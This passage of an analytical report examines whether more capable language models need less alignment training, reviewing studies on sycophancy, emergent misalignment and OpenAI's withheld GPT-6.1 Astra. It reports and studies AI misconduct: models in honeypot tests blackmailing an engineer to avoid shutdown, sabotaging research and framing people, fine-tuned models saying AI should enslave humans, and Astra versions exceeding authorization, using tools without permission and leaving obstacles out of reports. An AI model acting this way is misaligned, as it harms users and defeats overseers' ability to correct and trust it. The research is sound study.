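Larger models can also start with worse faults for alignment training to remove. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to give the answer a user seems to want. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that sycophancy increased with size in Anthropic's models, up to 52 billion parameters, and that RLHF didn't reduce it and sometimes made it worse. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) test whether these findings hold for Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters.

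Wei and colleagues used questions with no correct answer, on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and the user stated a view first. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased sycophancy by 19.8%, and going from 62 to 540 billion added another 10.0%. Instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of task, increased it by 26.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model. They saw no clear reason why size should have this effect, but suggested that larger models may be better at identifying which answer fits the user's opinion. This is the problem described earlier, in which a more capable model predicts more accurately what people like to hear.

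The models also agreed with users about false claims that they otherwise rejected. Nearly all of the instruction-tuned models disagreed when asked whether 1 + 1 = 956446, but they tended to agree when the user claimed to believe it.

Wei and colleagues found a simple way to reduce this. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned them into true and false claims, such as whether a sentence expresses a positive opinion. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained the models to answer according to the facts. Before training, they removed the claims that a model got wrong without the user's opinion, because a model can't learn to put the truth before the user's view on claims it can't classify correctly.

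Training for 1,000 steps made models of every size 4.7% to 10.0% less sycophantic on the opinion questions. The larger models also rejected almost all the false sums, whatever the user believed, although the training data contained no arithmetic. But the 8-billion-parameter model agreed with every false sum. The authors suspect that it had been guessing whether claims were true, so the filter couldn't pick out the claims the model knew.

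In these experiments, the larger models needed more correction and also learned more from it. Wei and colleagues didn't test progressively smaller amounts of data, so their results don't show how much each size needed. The same 1,000 training steps took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest, which is about 144 times as much chip time. They note that ChatGPT and Bard showed little sycophancy in early trials, perhaps because of extra fine-tuning or hidden instructions. A trend in base models may therefore be weak evidence about the finished products.

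### Losing alignment after further training

Good behaviour also has to last through later training. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that further fine-tuning tends to move a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, and that this effect is stronger in larger models.

The theory treats a language model as a program that compresses all its training data but has limited capacity. When new data disturbs the model, its overall fit stays best if it keeps its fit to the larger dataset and loses some of its fit to the smaller one. According to the theory, the loss of fit to a dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment did (a hypothetical figure), the fit to the alignment data would deteriorate roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

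The proof depends on simplifying assumptions about how the data are distributed and treats all the training as if it happened together, so such figures are not forecasts. But the theory implies that alignment becomes easier to undo if developers increase the pretraining data without adding alignment data, which is a problem for the view that more capable models need less alignment training. A larger model might need fewer examples to learn good behaviour but more to make that behaviour last.

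To test the theory, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either safe replies or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. In Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger the model, the faster its score fell at first and the more slowly it fell afterwards. They found the same pattern with more pretraining in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. These versions are all the same size, so the amount of pretraining must explain the differences between them.

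Faster learning could produce much the same curves. A model that needs fewer examples to learn safe replies presumably also needs fewer to learn unsafe ones, whether or not it is returning to its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues read the later slowdown as a sign that the model is settling near that behaviour, but scores also level off when a model has learned most of what it can from the new examples. Researchers could test this by training the models towards a behaviour that is neither safe nor typical of pretraining and seeing whether larger models still change faster. Ji and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion parameters in this comparison and leave it to future research to measure how strongly the effect depends on size.

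Bai and colleagues mention research in which larger models were much less likely to forget old skills when they learned new ones. That seems to conflict with Ji and colleagues' result, but both could be true if larger models specifically retain what they learned in pretraining. They would then lose less general ability than smaller models during alignment training, but lose the alignment more easily afterwards.

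### Broad harm from a narrow dataset

A small amount of fine-tuning data can do a lot of harm. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model never gave misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

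Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up on the intentions that the examples imply. If they are right, the examples brought out a general character that the model could already produce. People who think more capable models need less alignment training believe that good examples work the same way.

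Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker recent models, but a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1, which is newer than GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so it doesn't depend on earlier alignment training.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, compared GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on about 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The gap between the two versions' scores tended to be wider in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.90 when they used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code.

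They also saved copies of the open models during training, which allows a rough estimate of how many bad examples each model could withstand. The last column below shows this estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of training steps by the 128 examples in each step.

| Model | Parameters | Average gap in score | Bad examples at the last safe copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.7 | 1,000 in both runs |
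| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.8 | 4,600 in one run |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.1 | 3,100 and 1,500 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 1.5 | 3,600 in one run |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.7 | 4,100 in one run |

Where the table lists only one run for a model, the other run showed no significant effect. The remaining seven open models, which have up to 120 billion parameters, showed no significant effect in either run.

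DeepSeek-V3.1 changed after the fewest bad examples, as we would expect if larger models learn faster from any training data. But its base version is the same size and took more than four times as many bad examples to change, so size can't be the only cause. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start got worse by more, even after controlling for size. Betley and colleagues, by contrast, found that the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder became misaligned more often than the post-trained version, although they advise caution about the exact rates.

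Comparisons within a single family also suggest that the effect grows with size. After training on insecure code, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed almost no effect, the 30-billion models showed no consistent effect, and the 235-billion model became misaligned in both runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite a study by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data led to about 42% misaligned answers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with at most 9% in an 8-billion one. The same 32-billion model showed no misalignment after training on insecure code, so the effect depends heavily on the data.

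Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that emergent misalignment may become reliable only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. That threshold probably applies only to insecure code, because Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which harmful medical, financial and sporting advice produced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. Dickson and colleagues found a slight but not statistically significant tendency for larger models to be less misaligned among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

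The measured rates also depend on the questions. Betley and colleagues' 20% comes from eight questions they selected because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add that the choice of judge and the cut-off for a bad answer can change the results, and that fine-tuning can damage a model's abilities in ways that look like misalignment. Such damage could distort comparisons between models of different sizes if small models are easier to damage. The same team tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave badly in very different ways.

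Two studies differ on whether developers can avoid the effect by stopping training early. In Schreiber and Goldstein's affected runs, the open models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last saved copy that was still safe, so most of the broader harm came from later training that added little to their performance on the task. Betley and colleagues are less hopeful, because their Qwen model kept getting better at the task as its misalignment grew.

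If larger models learn more from each example, a developer needs fewer good examples but has to screen out bad ones more strictly. Suppose a new model needs a tenth as many examples to make its behavior better or worse (an invented figure). The developer could collect 90% less data, but 600 flawed examples could do the damage that used to take 6,000. Anyone else who can fine-tune the model would also need only a tenth as many examples to change its behavior. However, these experiments used datasets made up entirely of bad examples, so they don't show what a few bad examples would do among many good ones.

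### What else differs between small and large models

Comparisons of models of different sizes are hard to interpret because other things usually differ too, including the pretraining data. Recent pretraining data contains many conversations with chatbots, so a few examples in alignment training may only bring out assistant behavior that a model has already learned to imitate. Even if every model in a family is trained on the same text, a larger one probably retains more of it, and would then seem to need less alignment training.

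Chatbot text in pretraining data can also hide a real effect of size, because a small model trained on a large model's output may behave more like the large one. Howe and colleagues note that larger models generated much of Qwen2.5's pretraining data, and they suspect this is one reason robustness varied less with size in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia.

In the older experiments, training on conversations with modern chatbots can't explain why the larger models responded better, because Pythia's training text dates from 2020 and Askell and colleagues' models date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. However, those models are far weaker than current ones.

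Models of different sizes may also differ in how much post-training they received. Besides their classifiers, Howe and colleagues tested the ready-made assistant versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful requests. Before any attack, the 0.5-billion-parameter assistant refused about 56% of the requests and the 14-billion-parameter one about 98%. The larger assistants were also consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from safety training. They may be right, but Qwen2.5's training procedure isn't fully public, and the larger assistants may have had more safety training or better examples. Fine-tuning the base models on identical data would remove this doubt, as it did for the classifiers.

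Differences in training settings can also look like effects of model size. The learning rate controls how much each example changes a model, and a rate that suits a small model may be wrong for a large one. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, its misalignment fell by 76.5%, and it kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. They chose a separate rate for each open model, which is reasonable, but differences in those rates could explain some of the differences between models.

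Even the number of parameters can be uncertain. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein used an outside estimate of 200 billion. The two open models that became misaligned in both runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, use only some of their parameters for each token. Schreiber and Goldstein counted every parameter, and counting only the active ones would make both models look much smaller. Since the correlation with size depends mainly on the models above 200 billion parameters, the counting method could change the result considerably.

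## How developers have cut the alignment data they need

In most of the size comparisons, larger models learned more from each example. Developers can also reduce the alignment data they need by writing better examples, or by moving part of the training signal to an earlier stage, where it isn't counted among the fine-tuning examples. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI reported both approaches in 2026. They didn't train small and large models on the same series of datasets, so their results mostly show how little data was enough for particular models.

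### Explaining the behaviour as well as showing it

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained this behaviour out of later models.

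Their main measure is a model's average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots, which are test situations that tempt it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The team then generated many situations much like the honeypots and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Despite this similarity, the rate fell only to 15%.

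They lowered the rate much further by changing how the responses were written. They gave the model an extra instruction while it generated the responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to oppose deception, then deleted it before training. The assistant still made the right choice in each transcript, but it now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the bad option. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%. The results were similar when the team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

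The most data-efficient training set was the least similar to the test. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security engineer at a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, right behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
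| Situations like the test, behaviour and reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset has 28 times fewer tokens than the largest honeypot dataset, but the difference in the number of conversations is probably smaller. The honeypot transcripts average about 3,000 tokens each, while the one advice conversation that Anthropic printed in full has roughly 900 words, or perhaps 1,200 tokens. If that length is typical, the advice dataset has about a tenth as many conversations.

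The model trained on the advice dataset also did better on a broad automated assessment than the models trained on honeypots. Anthropic had used honeypot training for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on close copies of a test can therefore make the test a worse guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

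To find out what made the advice effective, Kutasov and colleagues removed steps from the process that produced it. In the full process, Claude drafted a dilemma based on part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. It then improved the draft, wrote an answer, compared the answer with that part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. The misalignment rate was 2% when they skipped improving the dilemmas, within the margin of error of the full process, but 19% when they skipped rewriting the answers.

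So one round of editing accounts for nearly all of the benefit, and the saving came from better data. But the model's own ability also played a part, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and edited the data it was then trained on. It could already write a good answer when given the right part of the constitution, though it often didn't act that way in the tests. This supports the view that more capable models need less alignment training, since the training seems to have drawn on judgement the model already had. A weaker model might have edited the answers less well, but nobody tested this. The team expects newer models to need fewer steps.

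The same study contains slight evidence that greater capability doesn't help by itself. The team chose Sonnet 4 to write the data because Claude Opus 4, the larger model, was more prone to this kind of misalignment.

### Documents that come before the examples

The team also tried teaching the constitution through text that resembles pretraining data. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on this text and then fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail or the other test situations.

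This took far more text than the advice dataset. One version of the collection, with over 300 million tokens, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The starting points differ, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for the advice dataset, but the documents clearly don't reduce the total number of tokens needed. Their advantage is that a model can write them from a constitution that people write once.

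Kutasov and colleagues think the documents work because a model falls back on its pretraining in situations its alignment training doesn't cover. Science fiction is full of AIs that fight for survival, so a model that reads a test scenario as the opening of a dramatic story may continue it that way. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, and less to AIs in general.

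Li and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning data such documents can replace. They call their method model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The experiment mentioned earlier, where identical fine-tuning led to different values, used conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these tastes might value affordability, might favour American culture, or might just like cream cheese. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explain the preferences by affordability and another on documents that explain them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The first model came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions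 on political questions. Models trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly. In terms of the earlier calculation, the documents raised the starting probability of one set of values, so the model needed less evidence from the examples to adopt them.

The researchers then tried the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec about self-preservation that explained, for instance, why fear of being replaced can distort judgement. They fine-tuned the model on short conversations without tools, but in the tests it worked as a company's email agent and discovered that it might be replaced.

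| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is relevant to capability because the two models are the same size and Qwen3 is newer. Fine-tuning alone cut the older model's misalignment rate by less than a third and the newer one's by about three quarters. Better pretraining may explain the difference, which would fit the falling-need view, but differences in post-training may also explain it, and the comparison covers only two models.

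Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 to see how much data the documents saved. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained no written reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they did. These ratios are rough because each point comes from a single training run, whereas the rates in the table are averages of four runs. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 reached almost no misalignment even without the documents, so the documents no longer helped, at least on this test.

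The documents totaled 41 million tokens. At a ratio of 40, a developer who uses them could fine-tune on 1,250 examples instead of 50,000. If each example has 500 tokens (an invented figure), this removes about 24 million tokens of fine-tuning data but adds 41 million tokens of documents. The total falls only if the examples are longer than about 840 tokens. Most of the reduction in fine-tuning data therefore comes from moving training signal to an earlier stage. This can still be worthwhile, since one set of documents could serve many rounds of fine-tuning, and documents may be easier to produce than good examples.

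Li and colleagues also tested whether explaining the reasons in the spec itself helps. They expanded five rules with either explanations of the values behind them or more detailed rules of the same total length. Both changes reduced misalignment. With the original five rules, Qwen2.5 twisted its own policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. More detailed rules lowered this to 12%, and explanations lowered it to 2%. Since the token counts were equal, this difference came from the content of the data.

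### Replacing a twentieth of the reinforcement learning data

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a small amount of reinforcement learning on good conduct would carry over to other situations in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They began with fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that each call for one of these traits in one of twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. It also wrote criteria for grading the replies. In one conversation, a user is about to publish a blog post and asks whether a medical study that the model cited earlier is real. A good reply withdraws the claim instead of inventing a citation.

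They trained two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, one on the usual reinforcement learning data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by these conversations. They compared the models on 53 evaluations developed independently of the new data, some public and some internal to OpenAI. The second model did better on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the second model did significantly worse on three.

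A stricter version used only health conversations for the 5%. That model beat the ordinary one on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Although the health conversations contained nothing about code, the model resisted cheating on impossible coding tasks 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the ordinary model. It still cheated in most cases.

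This is good evidence for one prediction of the falling-need view, that training on a narrow set of situations will carry over to others. This carry-over is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples make a model worse in general. Developers would also save a lot of work if they didn't have to write examples for every field.

The benefit came from how the conversations were graded. With the original criteria, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, it didn't improve significantly on any of them. The number of conversations was the same in both runs, so it can't explain the difference.

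Some of the improvement may come from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. When the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals explain only part of the effect. It also didn't lose ability on the researchers' tests of science, maths and coding.

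The study doesn't show how little data would have been enough, because it has no runs with 1% or 2%. Five per cent of a large training run can also be many conversations. Since every run used the same kind of model, the results don't show whether a more capable one would have needed a smaller share. The researchers found that OpenAI's newer models tend to score higher on these traits, from o3 to GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, though openness to correction remained a relative weakness. However, those models differ in their alignment training as well as their capability.

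How far developers can cut alignment data this way depends on whether good behaviour comes from one underlying tendency or several. If honesty in medicine and honesty about code come from the same tendency, a developer can train it in either field. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models across many alignment evaluations and found that one common factor explained 28% of the variation in their scores, more than chance would produce. That factor left the other 72% unexplained, so some behaviours may still need their own training examples.

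### How much survives from pretraining

Developers can move alignment data even earlier, into pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this with 6.9-billion-parameter models that differ only in what their training text says about AI. The researchers removed most of the text about AI for one model. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behave well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

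The researchers tested the models with thousands of questions, each describing a situation and offering two possible actions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The researchers had written documents to match the main questions but not the second set.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Main questions | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
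| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random answers would be wrong half the time, so the unchanged base model did hardly better than chance on the main questions. The good documents made a large difference, and the effect carried over to questions they hadn't been written for.

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the models were also given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unchanged model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good documents 9%. The gap had been 36 points before post-training, so about 70% of it remained. The effect of the bad documents did not last. After post-training, the model with bad documents behaved better than the unchanged one, perhaps because a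 model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it.

The good documents also worked when added late in the base model's training. A model that saw 500 million tokens of them in the last 1% of that training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after post-training. A model that saw about ten times as many, spread over the whole of training, did so 13.2% of the time. Average scores on general tests fell by two to four points in the models with good documents.

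The comparison with post-training is biased towards the documents because they dealt with deception and power-seeking, the subjects of the questions, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with dangerous or toxic requests. The researchers also left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use, so the surviving share could be smaller for a commercial model. They didn't vary the size of their models, which were too weak for realistic tests with tools.

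Some alignment signal may move into pretraining without anyone planning it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that companies train new models on answers and reasoning written by older ones. Developers choose most of this text for its correct solutions, but it can also pass on the older models' habits, even when developers try to filter them out. Like other chatbot text in pretraining data, this could make a new model seem to need fewer alignment examples. The article expresses more doubt about what models absorb from public discussion of AI, and says post-training removes most of the harm from stories about misaligned AI.

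### When training on chat stopped being enough

The Anthropic study that reports the largest savings also gives the clearest example of a growing need for alignment training. Nearly all the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat with no tool use. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it was not enough for Claude 4, which could also send emails and run commands on its own.

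Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the model misbehaved mainly because of a gap in coverage, rather than because other parts of the training had taught it to. One reason was that alignment improved during further reinforcement learning. If the rewards had been encouraging blackmail, more training should have made the blackmail worse.

One remedy was to make the existing training more varied. The team added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to conversations in which a user makes a harmful request, leaving the request itself unchanged. The tools were useless for the task, and the model never had to act by itself. Its behaviour on the honeypots still improved somewhat faster than with the plain conversations.

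New uses did create a need for more alignment training, but training on 3 million tokens of chats giving advice to users nearly eliminated the misbehaviour in the tests, which weakens the case that demand for alignment training is growing. Those chats contained no tool use, so chat can teach a model how to act as an agent if it covers the right reasons. Anthropic has used these methods in its production models starting with Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests.

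Anthropic arrived at the remedy that needed little data only after finding the problem, tracing its cause and trying many datasets that didn't work as well. The team says it has no systematic evidence on how well the methods will work as models become more capable.

### The Astra model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's experience in late 2026 shows that alignment can get worse from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had been an improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI said it had made changes at every stage, from the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning.

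OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release in late September after internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model had also tried to use a tool or service without proper permission.

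Origo adds that the problem came partly from OpenAI's decision to design the model to work more independently and not give up easily when it met an obstacle. Some obstacles are there for a reason, and a model that no longer stops at every one has to know which it may get past. Training for persistence can therefore create a new need for alignment training, even in a model that learns quickly.

The decision shows that an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next, and that OpenAI's standard was high enough to stop a release. It doesn't show how much alignment signal the model had received or how much more it needed. OpenAI may have given it less than it gave GPT-6 Astra, or about the same amount with poorer results.

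About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg reports that in the meantime OpenAI had paused training for its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

OpenAI's summary says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. The blogger thezvi quotes the summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the challenge grows with each model and the tests become more misleading. OpenAI also found more signs that the new model recognises when it is being tested, which gives some support to the claim about misleading tests. If the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere, an equal score could hide a decline. Even if it behaves the same in both, the failure-rate argument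 still applies, because whether an equal score is good enough depends on how much more people let the model do.

### Whether post-training has grown

Developers might do less alignment training if more capable models needed less of it, but the leading companies don't seem to publish figures that would show whether they do. They say more about their methods than about how much data they use, and they rarely separate data that improves a model's abilities from data that improves its behavior.

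The Allen Institute's recipe for its open one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model had about 860,000 supervised fine-tuning examples and 370,000 preference pairs. The Olmo 3 data that *Alignment Pretraining* used had 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs. The fine-tuning set was therefore about 2.5 times as large, and the preference set about a quarter smaller. The comparison is rough because the recipes are for different models, and two data points from one developer aren't enough to establish a trend.

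In Olmo 3's post-training data, safety examples make up about 150,000 of the conversations (7%) and 26,000 of the preference pairs (10%). Most of the rest covers science, general chat and following instructions. Safety examples aren't the only ones that contribute to alignment, because ordinary chat also shows a model how to treat people.

Shares can also mislead because they depend on the amount of other data. If a developer doubled everything except the safety data, the safety share of the conversations would fall from 7% to under 4%, although the model would receive the same number of safety examples. The 5% in OpenAI's study has the same limitation.

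Anthropic's description of its own field suggests that the growth is mainly in capability training. Kutasov and colleagues write that the collections of tasks companies use for reinforcement learning on capabilities are "changing and increasing rapidly", and give this as the reason standard alignment data may no longer generalize as well as it did. If so, alignment datasets could stay small, but developers would have to keep revising them as they train models on new kinds of tasks.
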